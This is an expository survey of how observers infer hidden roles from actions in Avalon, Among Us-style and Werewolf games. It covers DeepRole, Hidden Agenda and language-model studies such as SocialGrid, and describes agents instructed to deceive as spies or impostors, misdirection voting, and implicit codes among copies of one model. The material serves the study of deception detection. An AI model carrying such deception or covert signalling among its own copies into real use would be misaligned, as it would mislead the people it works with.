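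Imitating innocent players is easy in Mafia because the killing takes place at night, out of sight. It is harder in Avalon. Spies who always play success look exactly like loyal players, but they never sink a mission, and in the simplified game without Merlin they would lose every time. To win, they must at some point do something a loyal player would not, which gives observers a chance to identify them. A skilled spy tries to make such actions few and ambiguous.

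### Inverse planning as a source of behaviour models

The example assumed the figures 0.8 and 0.5. An observer could estimate them by counting what spies and loyal players did in past games, but those counts might not apply to a new map or a new set of players. Cognitive scientists have developed another method, called inverse planning. The observer assumes that people choose actions that serve their goals, works out how someone with each possible goal would act, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the action.

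Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, applied this to social goals. In their model, an agent that wants to help another gains when the other gains, an agent that wants to hinder loses when the other gains, and both pay a small cost for moving. A planning program calculates the long-run value of each action for each goal. The probability of an action is then

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

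The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and when β is large it almost always picks the best action.

This formula can produce the voting probabilities in the Avalon example. A loyal player who has no idea whether a team is sound gains equally from approving and rejecting it, so the probability of approval is 0.5. A spy who sees a partner on the team gains from approving. If the difference in value multiplied by β is about 1.4, the spy approves with probability 0.8, and doubling β raises this to 0.94. A behaviour model of this kind can also cover situations the observer has never seen, provided the observer understands what each side is trying to achieve.

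To test whether people reason like this, Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults short animations of two agents in a maze containing a flower and a tree. The small agent wanted to reach one of the two. The large agent could push the small one around, and in half the scenarios it could also move a boulder. Each of the 24 scenarios stopped at four points, which made 96 clips. After each clip, the participants said whether the large agent was heading for the flower, heading for the tree, helping the small agent or hindering it.

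Ullman and colleagues compared these judgements with the inverse planning model and with a rival model that used only ten visual cues, such as how far apart the agents were and whether they were getting closer. Inverse planning correlated with people's judgements at 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering, where 1 is perfect agreement. The cue model reached 0.67 and 0.66, even though the researchers had fitted it to these same judgements. It was slightly better than inverse planning at recognising that an agent wanted the flower or the tree, which the direction of movement usually reveals. But when the researchers fitted the cue model to the scenes without a boulder and tested it on the scenes with one, its correlation was only 0.42.

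Helping and hindering are hard to recognise from cues because they can take many forms. Pushing someone forward, clearing a boulder away and stepping aside can all be helping. People and the inverse planning model still disagreed at times. In one scenario, the large agent pushed the small one a single step towards the flower, then went to the tree. People took this as strong evidence of helping, but the model did not, because the small agent was almost at the flower already and a helper could have saved itself the effort. The correlations measure how closely the model agrees with people, and it is not obvious whose interpretation is better when they differ.

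An action also depends on what the agent believes, and *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extends the method to include beliefs. In its main example, a student walks past a Korean food truck, looks around the corner of a building, sees a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he was hoping for the Mexican truck, which is nowhere in the scene, and had thought it might be around the corner. A version of the model that assumed he always knew where every truck was could not predict people's judgements about his beliefs at all. Similarly, in Among Us, walking away from a body is suspicious only if the player could have seen it.

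In the study by Baker and colleagues, a simple rule based on the student's movements predicted people's judgements about his beliefs about as well as a full model of the mind did, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. The rule did much worse on judgements about what he wanted, with a correlation of 0.62 against the full model's 0.91. The results therefore do not show that people need a full model of the mind for every such judgement.

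Hidden-role games also require the observer to work out who is cooperating with whom. In *Theory of Minds* (2019), Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues studied this with three hunters on a grid. A hunter can catch a hare alone for one point, while a stag is worth 20 points but takes at least two hunters, who share the reward. Their program lists every way of dividing the hunters into teams, calculates how each team would move, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each division. Its results closely matched the judgments of 37 people who watched nine such scenes, and a single move was often enough to reveal the hunters' intentions. In one scene, people recognized that two hunters were cooperating sooner than the program did, perhaps because they expected cooperation from the start. Researchers have since combined the approach with language models, as in *Towards Machine Theory of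 Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025).

None of the agents in these three studies had a reason to hide its goal. The hunters gain nothing from looking uncooperative, and the large agent in the maze does not care what the audience thinks. A spy has a reason to hide, so a model of its behaviour has to include the value of not being suspected. This leads to a regress. A naive spy approves any team with a partner on it. An observer who expects this will suspect players who approve such teams, so a cleverer spy will vote as loyal players do, and a cleverer observer will stop relying on votes. Modellers usually cut the regress off after a fixed number of steps, but an observer who stops one step earlier than the spies will be systematically misled. Ullman and colleagues stopped at the first level, where an agent can consider how another agent reasons about its goals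 and actions, but nothing more deeply nested.

### Why actions differ from cheap talk

The economic theory of cheap talk helps explain why actions can be more trustworthy than words, even when a player can imitate loyal actions. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that free, unverifiable messages can have value, and uses a simple example to show when a listener can rely on them.

A company called Rayco wants to give Sally a demanding job if her ability is high and an easier one if it is low, but only Sally knows her ability. If she would be bored or overwhelmed in the wrong job, she wants the company to know the truth, so it can safely believe what she tells it. If she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability because it pays better, she will claim high ability either way, and the company learns nothing. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants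 the listener to believe it only when it is true.

In Avalon, "I am loyal" is not self-signalling, because spies want the others to believe it as much as loyal players do. The statement is about equally probable under every assignment of roles, so it cancels out in Bayes' rule, as does a vote that spies and loyal players cast alike. If two loyal players knew each other's roles, they would be in Sally's position in the first version, with no reason to lie, but in the game neither can tell whether the speaker is a teammate or a spy.

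An action can reveal a player's hidden role when it affects who wins. A spy on a mission can play success to look loyal, but this gives the other side a point. That discourages spies from imitating loyal players, so the two are likely to behave differently at least some of the time. Economists describe a related effect as costly signalling, in which people reveal something about themselves by doing what others in a different position would not find worthwhile. Even a dishonest action can be informative if it is more attractive to one side than to the other.

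By this standard, a public vote in Avalon falls between a mission card and a remark. A player's vote decides the outcome only when the other four are evenly split, which happens about 38% of the time if each of them approves with probability 0.5. Otherwise, the vote affects only what the others think of the voter. Spies can therefore often vote as a loyal player would without changing the outcome, so an observer should generally give votes less weight than mission results.

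### Signals in a silent game

Players can still communicate through their actions when a game has no messages. *RLupus* (Brandizzi, Grossi and Iocchi, 2021), a study of Werewolf, distinguishes explicit communication, whose sole purpose is to affect what others think, from implicit communication through actions that have a second meaning. A silent game prevents only the explicit kind. In Avalon, a leader who must send two of the five players on a mission has ten teams to choose from, and the choice shows the others whom the leader appears to trust. A loyal player might also reject a team mainly to warn the others about someone on it. In a game with a map, a player can follow a suspect around or stay close to someone who seems to need protection.

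Players can develop such signals without a ready-made language. Brandizzi and colleagues trained villagers by trial and error against werewolves that followed a fixed strategy. Some of the villagers could send initially meaningless strings of numbers. The villagers won 4.4% of games without these strings, 19% with a single number that could take two values, and 45% with nine such numbers. When each of the nine numbers could take nine values, they won only 19%, possibly because a larger code is harder to learn. These signals were separate from the votes and sending them carried no penalty, so the experiment shows that players can develop a code from scratch, but not that they would develop one from votes or movements.

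A code of this kind also has to work when opponents are in the game. Carminati and colleagues point out that loyal players could discover all the roles in the first round if they agreed on a passphrase that the other team did not know. They therefore define optimal play on the assumption that the hidden team knows the majority's strategy and responds to it as well as possible. This assumption is pessimistic for human groups with private habits, but it may be realistic when copies of one language model play every role, since a spy would then recognise any convention that the loyal copies follow. Such signals may still be useful evidence, but an observer who trusts them gives the spies another behaviour to imitate.

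## Can a machine infer roles while ignoring everything said?

To identify spies who are trying to look loyal, an observer needs a model of behaviour that accounts for this pretence. DeepRole, a 2019 program that plays Avalon, calculated one by playing against itself. It then played with people on a public website and did at least as well as they did, without reading or writing any messages. Its only inputs were its own role, the proposed teams, the votes and the mission results. DeepRole is not a language model; Serrino and colleagues built it at MIT and Harvard by adapting methods from poker programs.

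### How DeepRole updates its role belief

DeepRole starts by giving each of the 60 role assignments a probability of 1/60. As the game goes on, it applies Bayes' rule to all of them together:

belief in an assignment ∝ 1/60 × consistency check × product of the five players' action probabilities

The consistency check is 1 if the assignment could have produced what everyone has seen, and 0 otherwise. The action probabilities come from strategies that DeepRole calculated for each role.

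Mission cards are secret, so the program has to deduce who played what separately for each assignment of roles. Suppose players 2 and 3 go on a mission and one fail card turns up. If Player 2 is a spy and Player 3 is loyal, Player 2 must have played it. For that assignment, the program therefore uses the probability that a spy in Player 2's position would play fail.

The formula needs the consistency check, which sets impossible assignments to zero, because the program calculates each player's probability separately. Without the check, if an assignment made players 2 and 3 both loyal, each would get a probability of 1, since loyal players always play success. The product would also be 1, even though two loyal players cannot produce a fail card. If spies play fail with probability 0.8, as in the earlier example, this impossible assignment would score higher than those with one spy on the mission.

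The result is the belief of an outsider who sees only public events. Each player can add private knowledge by deleting the assignments that contradict it and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. For example, an ordinary loyal player who knows only their own card is left with 24 of the 60 assignments. DeepRole also uses the public belief to estimate how its own actions look to others. In the MIT News article *Bot can beat humans in multiplayer hidden-role games*, Jack Serrino gives the example of a two-person mission that fails with the bot on it. The bot will probably not propose that team again, because the other players now know that the team includes a spy.

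### Where the behaviour model comes from

DeepRole calculates its strategies by counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), without learning from records of human games. CFR improves a strategy by reducing regret over past choices. The program starts with a rough strategy for every player in every role and then repeats three steps.

1. For each decision, it calculates how well the player would do on average by following the current strategy, and how well by always taking each available action instead.
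2. The difference is the regret for that action. The program adds it to a running total and resets the total to zero if it falls below zero.
3. In the next round, the player takes each action with a probability proportional to its total.

If a spy's totals are 3 for approving a team and 1 for rejecting it, the spy will approve with probability 0.75 in the next round. The method is called "counterfactual" because it weights each situation by how likely the other players' actions are to lead there, as if the player had been trying to reach it.

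CFR adjusts all the strategies together, so once approving a partner's team becomes a sign of guilt, spies do it less. Spies and observers could keep trying to outthink each other indefinitely, and CFR handles this by repeatedly adjusting both sides instead of stopping at a fixed level of reasoning.

These adjustments may not lead to optimal play. According to MIT News, CFR eventually arrives at a strategy that at worst ties against any opponent. That guarantee applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Serrino and colleagues acknowledge that it does not extend to games with more players, but they tested whether the method would work in Avalon anyway.

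Avalon is also far too large to calculate through to the end. Serrino and colleagues therefore divided it into parts, each beginning with a proposal. The parts differ in the number of successful missions (zero to two), the number of failed missions (zero to two) and the proposal's place among the up to five in its round. That makes 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 parts, and each has its own neural network, a program that learns to estimate the loyal side's probability of winning under each of the 60 assignments, given the proposer and the current belief over those assignments. DeepRole then only has to look ahead to the next proposal, where it uses the network's estimates in place of the rest of the game.

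Because each network takes the public belief as an input, the calculated value of an action includes its effect on the player's reputation. A spy who votes suspiciously changes the belief that goes into the next network, which lowers the spies' estimated chances of winning. The inverse planning models of helpers and hunters did not include this effect.

Serrino and colleagues trained the networks in reverse order, starting with those for the last stages of the game, so that each one could rely on those already trained. For each network, they generated 120,000 situations and ran 1,500 rounds of CFR on every one. The process took about 48 hours on 480 processor cores.

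"Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games" compares three versions of DeepRole in simulated games. The full version was the strongest. The second strongest had a simpler final layer in its networks but kept the consistency check, which rules out impossible role assignments. The weakest had the same simpler layer and no check. Since the two weaker versions differed only in the check, the gap between them is good evidence that ruling out impossible assignments improves play.

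DeepRole also did better than most of the other programs it faced. One of these, LogicBot, keeps a list of the role assignments that are still possible and picks one at random to guide each decision, so it uses hard constraints but no soft evidence. When at least two of the other four players were copies of DeepRole, the fifth player always won more often as DeepRole than as LogicBot or any other program. However, LogicBot also lacks DeepRole's planning, so the difference in their win rates does not measure the effect of soft evidence alone.

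### DeepRole among human players

Serrino and colleagues collected 2,189 games in which people and DeepRole played together on the website ProAvalon. The most important comparison is between DeepRole and a human, each playing with four other humans. DeepRole won 60.0% of its 80 games, with a standard error of 5.5 points, and humans won 48.1%, with a standard error of 1.2. The standard error is the typical size of chance variation in a figure, and researchers usually treat a gap of less than about two standard errors as compatible with chance.

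| Other four players | Role | DeepRole wins | Human wins | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | All | 60.0% | 48.1% | 11.9 | 2.1 |
| Humans | Loyal | 51.4% | 40.3% | 11.1 | 1.3 |
| Humans | Spy | 67.4% | 59.7% | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| DeepRole | All | 46.9% | 38.8% | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| DeepRole | Loyal | 34.4% | 25.6% | 8.8 | 5.3 |
| DeepRole | Spy | 65.6% | 57.8% | 7.8 | 3.6 |

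In the games with humans, the overall gap is only just over two standard errors, and the gaps for each role are within the noise. DeepRole played just 37 of these games as a loyal player and 43 as a spy. This split raises its overall score because spies win more often than loyal players, and DeepRole was a spy in 54% of its games, compared with the 40% expected from a fair deal. Weighting its two win rates by the normal 60:40 split lowers its score from 60.0% to 57.8% and the gap to about 1.7 standard errors. DeepRole was probably better than the average human in these groups, but 80 games are too few to be confident.

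The samples with four DeepRole players are much larger. A single human joined four copies of the program in 1,451 games, and these humans clearly won less often than a fifth copy did, both as loyal players and as spies. But these games suited DeepRole unusually well, because it had learned its model of other players' behaviour by playing against itself. In a group of copies, its assumptions about the others were close to correct, while the human had to work out the habits of four unfamiliar players and had nobody to talk to. The result shows that DeepRole is better than people at reading copies of itself, which is less impressive than being better at reading people.

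Serrino and colleagues compared DeepRole with the average player on the site rather than with the best, and they could not measure how skilled their human opponents were in absolute terms. Their data therefore do not establish the superhuman level of play that Blum (2019) attributed to DeepRole in *Friend or foe?*, a news article from a research centre involved in the project.

Win rates measure inference only indirectly, since they also depend on how well a player acts on its beliefs. DeepRole's beliefs about roles can be examined directly. When it played as a loyal member with four humans, the probability it gave to the true roles rose quickly in games where three missions succeeded, but in games where three missions failed, it often had not identified the spies.

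Serrino and colleagues also had DeepRole follow games between five humans from the seat of one loyal player, without making any decisions. The probability it assigned to the true pair of spies again rose as the game went on, and rose faster in games with three successes. This is the study's best evidence that the program can infer roles from human actions, because its own play could not affect the outcome. The faster rise is harder to interpret. Serrino and colleagues suggest that games with three successes contained more informative actions, but the human players in those games may also have identified the spies and voted accordingly.

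DeepRole's actions were sometimes worse than its beliefs. *An NLP Interface for Social AI Agents in The Resistance* (West and Fendt, 2025) called its deductive abilities very impressive but some of its play frustrating. Loyal bots sometimes rejected the fifth proposal of a round, which makes the spies win. They also delayed approving the right team when everyone already knew who the spies were.

In a recorded game, a DeepRole player with the role of Merlin voted against teams that contained no spies, and Serrino and colleagues interpreted this as a deliberate attempt to seem ignorant. West and Fendt saw ordinary loyal bots do the same thing, although those bots had no secret knowledge to hide, which casts doubt on that interpretation.

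### The humans could still talk

DeepRole ignored the chat, but the human players could write whatever they liked, and what they wrote could affect their votes. If one player persuaded two others that Player 4 was a spy, DeepRole had no access to the argument, but it could use the fact that all three rejected every team with Player 4 on it. Players could also chat in the games between five humans. The study therefore shows that one player can do well while ignoring the conversation, but it does not show that a group would do as well without any conversation.

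Silence may have helped DeepRole. Spies normally have to lie in the chat, and a human who refused to talk would look suspicious. But everyone knew which players were bots and that bots never spoke, so DeepRole's silence revealed nothing about its role. Silence also kept it from defending itself against an accusation or explaining to its teammates why a team was unsafe.

Groups of only DeepRole players were silent, and the loyal side won 34.4% of their games. For comparison, Carminati and colleagues calculated that if players can send both public and private messages, the loyal side can win two in three games of five-player Avalon against the best possible spies. Without Merlin's knowledge, it can win only three in ten. An Assassin who guesses at random finds Merlin one time in three, so two in three is the most the loyal side can win. To reach that rate, loyal players have to use everything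 Merlin knows without giving the Assassin any clue.

The comparison is loose because DeepRole's spies were not the best possible, the rules differed slightly, and the optimal strategies rely on elaborate protocols that people would struggle to follow. Still, the comparison suggests that the main disadvantage of silence in Avalon is that Merlin can pass on information only through proposals and votes.

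DeepRole's belief is a list of probabilities, so it is easy to put into words. West and Fendt used these probabilities to choose remarks from about 100 templates. For instance, a bot tells another player "I know you're a spy" only if it assigns this a probability of at least 90%. Of the 30 students who played with these bots, 73% agreed that the remarks had influenced their choices.

### Learning to move and vote in Hidden Agenda

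Avalon has no map, so DeepRole never had to interpret movements or work out what another player could have seen. *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that had to do this in a game inspired by Among Us. Four crewmates collect fuel cells from the corners of a ship and deposit them in the middle, while one impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. Each agent sees only a small area around itself, mostly in the direction it is facing. The crewmates win by depositing enough fuel or voting out the impostor, and the impostor wins when only one crewmate is left.

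A vote begins as soon as a crewmate standing outside the beam's range sees the impostor fire it, or after 200 time steps if nobody does. The game then moves all active players to a voting room for 25 time steps. They can change their votes at every step and see how the others voted at the previous step. Only the final votes count, and a player who receives at least half of them is out of the game.

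Hidden Agenda has no language, but players can use their votes in the first 24 steps as a simple form of cheap talk, because those votes carry no penalty and decide nothing. In SocialGrid, by contrast, agents vote independently.

Kopparapu and colleagues trained the agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually comes to prefer those that earn more reward. At each point during training, the agent also had to predict every player's role from its memory of the game, and the training program corrected the prediction using the true roles. The part of the program that estimates how well the game is going also received the true roles and the distances to other players. The agents had none of this information when choosing actions.

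Kopparapu and colleagues ran the training ten times, for a billion time steps each. In five runs, the impostor ended up winning most games by freezing the crewmates. In three, the crewmates usually won by voting out the impostor, and in two they usually won by finishing the task. A side that succeeded early tended to keep winning, because the other side won too rarely to learn what worked. In the runs that the crewmates came to dominate, they had become better at predicting roles early in training.

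Standard agents without the extra help did much worse as crewmates. All ten of their runs ended with the impostor winning mainly by freezing. These agents earned rewards for winning and smaller ones for collecting and depositing fuel, and they lost points when the impostor froze them. These rewards were evidently not enough for the crewmates to develop a reliable defence. The improved agents had both the role predictions and the other information, so the experiment does not show how much each helped.

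When crewmates won by finishing the task, they formed two pairs whose members stayed close together while collecting fuel. Human players of Among Us use the same tactic, because an impostor who attacks one partner exposes itself to the other. The partners also tended to cast the same final vote. Kopparapu and colleagues discuss this as a possible way of sharing information through votes, but partners who stay together also see the same events and may reach the same conclusion independently.

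One recorded game shows how observation could lead to both a wrong vote and a right one. The orange impostor stayed close to the pink crewmate, fired at it and missed. The others apparently could not tell which of the two had fired, and they voted out pink. The impostor then followed the green crewmate and missed again. Green, which now had direct evidence, voted for orange at almost every step of the next vote. The purple crewmate eventually switched to orange too, perhaps persuaded by green's persistence, and the crewmates won.

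The crewmate agents may have learned one particular impostor's habits rather than how to recognise impostors in general. Each agent played only one role throughout its training, always with the same four others, so the crewmates faced a single impostor for up to a billion time steps. Kopparapu and colleagues did not report how the crewmates would do against an unfamiliar impostor.

### What a prompted language model lacks

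Both systems trained extensively on a single game. DeepRole's networks learned from 5.4 million calculated situations, and the Hidden Agenda agents learned from long experience and being told the true roles afterwards. A language model that receives only the rules and a record of the game so far has to predict players' behaviour from general knowledge of people and games. That knowledge lets it attempt a new game at once, which DeepRole cannot do, but it may be a poor guide to how often a particular spy will play a fail card. In *AvalonBench* (2023), the best prompted model won 22.2% of its games on the loyal side, while a rule-based bot won 38.2%.

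DeepRole also stores its beliefs about roles separately and updates them with an exact procedure. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, give a simple case in which this matters. Two of five players are spies. A mission with Alice and Bob fails, and so does one with Carol and Dave. Each pair must contain exactly one spy, so Eve, who went on neither mission, must be loyal. DeepRole's consistency check would leave 24 of the 60 assignments, and Eve is loyal in all of them.

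Versions of the language model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) missed this. Rahimirad and colleagues print one wrong answer, which gives every player a 50% chance of being a spy. Larger models solved the problem but had more trouble as games grew longer. All 45 of DeepRole's networks together have only about 750,000 parameters, roughly a ten-thousandth as many as the smaller DeepSeek model. They don't have to infer that Eve is loyal, because the program around them has already ruled out every alternative.

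## What happened when language-model agents had to judge by actions alone?

In SocialGrid, prompted language models have to find hidden impostors without any discussion. In 2026, Shindo and colleagues ran a league of six openly available models on it. On average, 29.9% of the crewmates' votes named an impostor, slightly below the study's 33% baseline for random voting.

In *CSP4SDG*, Xu, Meng and colleagues (2025) had earlier asked a language model to work out roles from the votes and mission results of human Avalon games, without any dialogue. In SocialGrid, models must also gather the evidence themselves, because they see only what happens near them.

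### The grid and its rules

The standard map has four rooms arranged in a square, each 10 by 10 tiles, with doors between them. Five crewmates and two impostors start at random positions. An agent can see up to four tiles in every direction, and walls block its view, so it never sees more than about a fifth of the map at once. It receives this view as a small grid of text characters, along with its position, its tasks, its last five steps and the actions it can take.

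During the task phase, agents walk around, open doors and work on tasks. Each crewmate has three tasks, which take 3, 8 and 13 actions. An impostor can kill a crewmate directly in front of it, then has to wait before killing again. The impostors' instructions name their partner and include advice to kill only when no other player is within two tiles and to pretend to work on tasks when someone is nearby.

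A voting phase begins every 200 steps, or when someone reports a body or presses the emergency button. Each agent then independently votes for a player or skips the vote. The player with the most votes leaves the game, but nobody leaves if there is a tie. Shindo and colleagues describe the game as having no communication, although they mention in an appendix that agents write statements in their own defence when they vote. The only outputs requested in the voting instructions are the agent's reasoning, a vote and a set of trust scores, so the other players probably never saw such statements.

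Each side wins as in Among Us, except that the impostors need only equal the crewmates in number. The game therefore ends once three crewmates are gone, whether the impostors killed them or the crewmates voted them out by mistake.

### Help with navigation

An agent that keeps getting stuck will miss most of what the others do, so bad votes could result from bad navigation. To gauge this problem, Shindo and colleagues first ran games with seven crewmates and no impostors. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, completed only half of its tasks.

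Shindo and colleagues therefore built a planning aid, which calculates the shortest route to each task and adds the best next action to the agent's instructions. With this help, GPT-OSS-120B completed every task, and the other models improved substantially. The league used the aid at full strength so that failures to find impostors could not be blamed on poor navigation. However, the aid can also guide impostors towards crewmates they can see, and they found that it increased the impostors' advantage.

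The models had little chance to reason at length before answering. GPT-OSS-120B ran at its "low" reasoning setting, and Shindo and colleagues turned extended reasoning off for the DeepSeek and Qwen models.

### Detection accuracy, trust and the Brier score

The simplest measure is detection accuracy, which counts only the crewmates' votes:

detection accuracy = votes for impostors ÷ all votes cast

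Detection accuracy excludes skipped votes. If a crewmate skips the first vote, then votes once for another crewmate and twice for an impostor, its detection accuracy is 2/3, or 67%.

At the start of a game, two of the six other players are impostors, so a crewmate who votes at random is right 33% of the time. That rises to 40% after one other crewmate is out of the game and to 50% after two. Shindo and colleagues still use 33% throughout. They argue that most votes take place early, and that failing to beat 33% is more telling because it is the easiest level to beat.

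A vote names only one player and doesn't show how certain the voter is. At each vote, agents therefore also give every other living player a trust score from 0 (definitely an impostor) to 1 (definitely a crewmate). One minus this score is the agent's stated probability that the player is an impostor. Because each player is scored separately, the scores can't show how one player's role depends on another's, whereas a full role belief can.

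The Brier score measures how far such probabilities are from the truth:

Brier score = average of ((1 − trust) − y)²

Here y is 1 if the player is an impostor and 0 if not. A lower score is better, and a perfect score is 0. Trust volatility measures how much the scores move:

trust volatility = average of |trust at this vote − trust at the previous vote|

Suppose a crewmate rates Player 6, who is an impostor, at three successive votes.

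| Vote | Trust in Player 6 | Stated probability of impostor | Squared gap from 1 | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | – |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.26 | 0.35 |

The Brier score for this pair of players is 0.26, and the volatility is 0.35. SocialGrid calculates both figures for every such pair and averages them for each voter.

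Squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome gives agents a reason to state what they believe. If a player has a 30% chance of being an impostor, an agent that states 0.3 has an expected score of 0.21. An agent that rounds down to 0 has a worse expected score of 0.30, because the occasional large error raises the score more than the small improvements lower it.

Shindo and colleagues give 0.33 as the random level for the Brier score, which is the average for an agent that chooses its trust scores at random between 0 and 1. An agent can do better without observing anything. If it gives everyone a trust score of 0.5, which the instructions define as uncertainty, it scores 0.25. If it uses the number of impostors to give each of the six other players a one-in-three chance of being an impostor, it scores 0.22.

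Volatility is harder to interpret. Shindo and colleagues treat lower values as better, but an agent that never changes its mind has a volatility of 0, and a crewmate who has just witnessed a killing should trust the killer much less than before.

### The league

In each match, one model controlled all five crewmates and another controlled both impostors. The league's six models formed 30 such pairings. They played 952 games in total, some on the standard map and the rest on one with rooms of 14 by 14 tiles.

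| Model | Wins as crewmates, standard map | Wins as crewmates, larger map | Wins as impostors, standard map | Wins as impostors, larger map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.4% | 17.0% | 98.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.5% | 5.2% | 97.6% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 5.5% | 3.3% | 92.7% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.7% | 7.6% | 88.5% | 93.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.1% | 1.1% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
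| Phi-4-reasoning 14B | 2.6% | 6.5% | 86.2% | 93.7% |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Overall, the impostors won about 92.7% of games. Shindo and colleagues attribute this to crewmates failing to finish their tasks in time, even with the planning aid. They acknowledge that the rules may favour impostors, for instance in how long they must wait between killings.

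GPT-OSS-120B won by far the most games as crewmates, but Llama 3.1 was the most accurate at detecting impostors. Llama 3.1's accuracy was 32%, yet it won only about one game in twenty. Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, which GPT-OSS-120B had done best in the games without impostors. Gemma 3 had the lowest detection accuracy, at 26%. Accuracy was 28% when models played against copies of themselves and 30% when they played against other models, so familiarity with the impostors' way of playing gave the crewmates no advantage.

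Size made no clear difference to detection either. All six models, from 14 to 120 billion parameters, were near or below the 33% level.

Shindo and colleagues report trust scores for games in which GPT-OSS-120B controlled the impostors. Brier scores varied considerably between models, but most were close to 0.33, and volatility was about the same. An agent that picked new trust scores at random before every vote would average 0.33 on both measures. A crewmate that ignored everything it saw and gave everyone a 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25, so most models' stated beliefs were less accurate than that.

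Simpler maps did not improve detection. In a separate experiment, Shindo and colleagues varied the number of rooms from 4 to 16. The share of tasks completed fell from 46% on the smallest map to 30% on the largest, but detection accuracy stayed around 33% on all of them. They take this as evidence that navigation problems do not explain the poor detection. Each model played only three games per map, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

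### The reasons behind 64,184 votes

At each vote, agents wrote a short explanation before naming a suspect. Shindo and colleagues sorted the explanations for 64,184 crewmate votes by searching for typical phrases.

| Kind of explanation | Share of votes | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce evidence, such as "no evidence" or an arbitrary choice | 15.7% | 32.8% |
| Weak cues, such as "erratic" movement or standing still | 62.8% | 43.9% |
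| Strong evidence, such as seeing a killing | 12.5% | 48.2% |
| Other | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| All votes | 100% | 40.2% |

Crewmates often had no evidence to judge by. They then tended to give everyone the same trust score and vote arbitrarily, and they did about as well as chance. They voted more accurately when they had strong evidence, but this was rare, and even then about half their votes were wrong.

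Most votes relied on weak cues, and "erratic" was the most common of the words Shindo and colleagues counted. The agents got this idea partly from the voting instructions, which listed erratic movement and being near a body as suspicious. It is unclear how misleading the cues were. As a group, votes based on weak cues were slightly more accurate than average. But in a separate count of individual words, votes that mentioned loops, standing still or being near a body were less accurate than votes that did not.

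Shindo and colleagues report the accuracy for all votes as 40.2% in the table and 43.1% elsewhere. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the league average of 29.9%.

They also looked for over-trust, which can occur together with any of these explanations. In 46.7% of votes, the crewmate gave at least one impostor a trust score of 0.7 or higher, and only 33.4% of these votes named an impostor. In one example, a crewmate gave an impostor a score of 0.9 because that player had been completing tasks consistently. The low accuracy partly follows from how the category is defined, since a crewmate who strongly trusts one of the impostors is unlikely to vote for that player.

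The impostors cast 28,158 votes, all against crewmates. Shindo and colleagues classify 84.3% of these votes as misdirection because the impostor also gave its partner a trust score of at least 0.7. These votes are weak evidence about the impostors' theory of mind, because their instructions identified the partner and told them to avoid voting against it.

Shindo and colleagues conclude that social reasoning in these models "remains near chance regardless of scale". They think the models rely on shallow rules of thumb instead of accumulating evidence about behaviour over time. They suggest that reliable social judgements may require new architectures and training methods as well as larger models.

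### Silent games later in 2026

Two later studies also had language models play hidden-role games in silence. No published silent test, including these two, has tested the strongest models of late 2026.

*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and open models with up to 32 billion parameters. It replayed 270 games of Werewolf and 270 of The Resistance without discussion, keeping the models, seats and roles from matching games with discussion. This isolates the effect of discussion much better than comparing separate sets of games would.

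In Werewolf, villagers other than the Seer cast 53% of their votes for a werewolf when they could talk and 40% when they could not. Random votes would have hit a werewolf 41% of the time. Without discussion, the werewolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 96% of their games with discussion and 30% without it.

The villagers' 40% is weak evidence of poor inference. On the first day of a silent game, they know only who died in the night, so even an ideal observer would have to guess. The Seer cast 60% of its votes for a werewolf but could not share what its checks had revealed.

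Removing the discussion also kept the models from writing out their reasoning before voting. He and colleagues tested whether this mattered by replacing each speaking turn with a private reasoning turn. The werewolves still won 69% of games, and GPT-5-mini's villagers won only 22%. The villagers had evidently been relying on what other players told them.

The Resistance is a better test of inference from actions because players can still see the proposed teams, the votes and the mission results. Without discussion, the spies' win rate rose from 59% to 70%. He et al. found that the two sides are evenly matched if everyone plays at random, so the 70% reflects how the models played and not a built-in advantage for the spies. The win rate does not measure how well the loyal players identified the spies, since they could also lose by acting badly on correct suspicions.

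The other study, *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), tested groups of agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, in games of Mafia. After each vote, the game revealed which side the eliminated player was on and how everyone had voted, so the agents had some behaviour to judge by in later votes. After each game, the agents rewrote private strategy notes, which they could use in the next game.

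Huang and Xiao measured each group against blind chance. If m of the n living players are mafia, a random elimination hits one with probability m/n. The actual probability, q, may differ from this, and they express the difference as a tilt, θ:

logit(q) = logit(m/n) + θ

A positive θ means that the group finds mafia more often than chance, and a negative θ means less often. Across nine combinations of group size and number of mafia, with 8 to 46 players, silent groups never did better than chance, and in six combinations they did worse. The lowest θ was −0.84, in games with 16 players and five mafia. At that θ, the probability of eliminating a mafioso on the first day is about 16%, compared with 31% by chance. The citizens won 2.8% of these games, but would have won about 15% if eliminations had been random.

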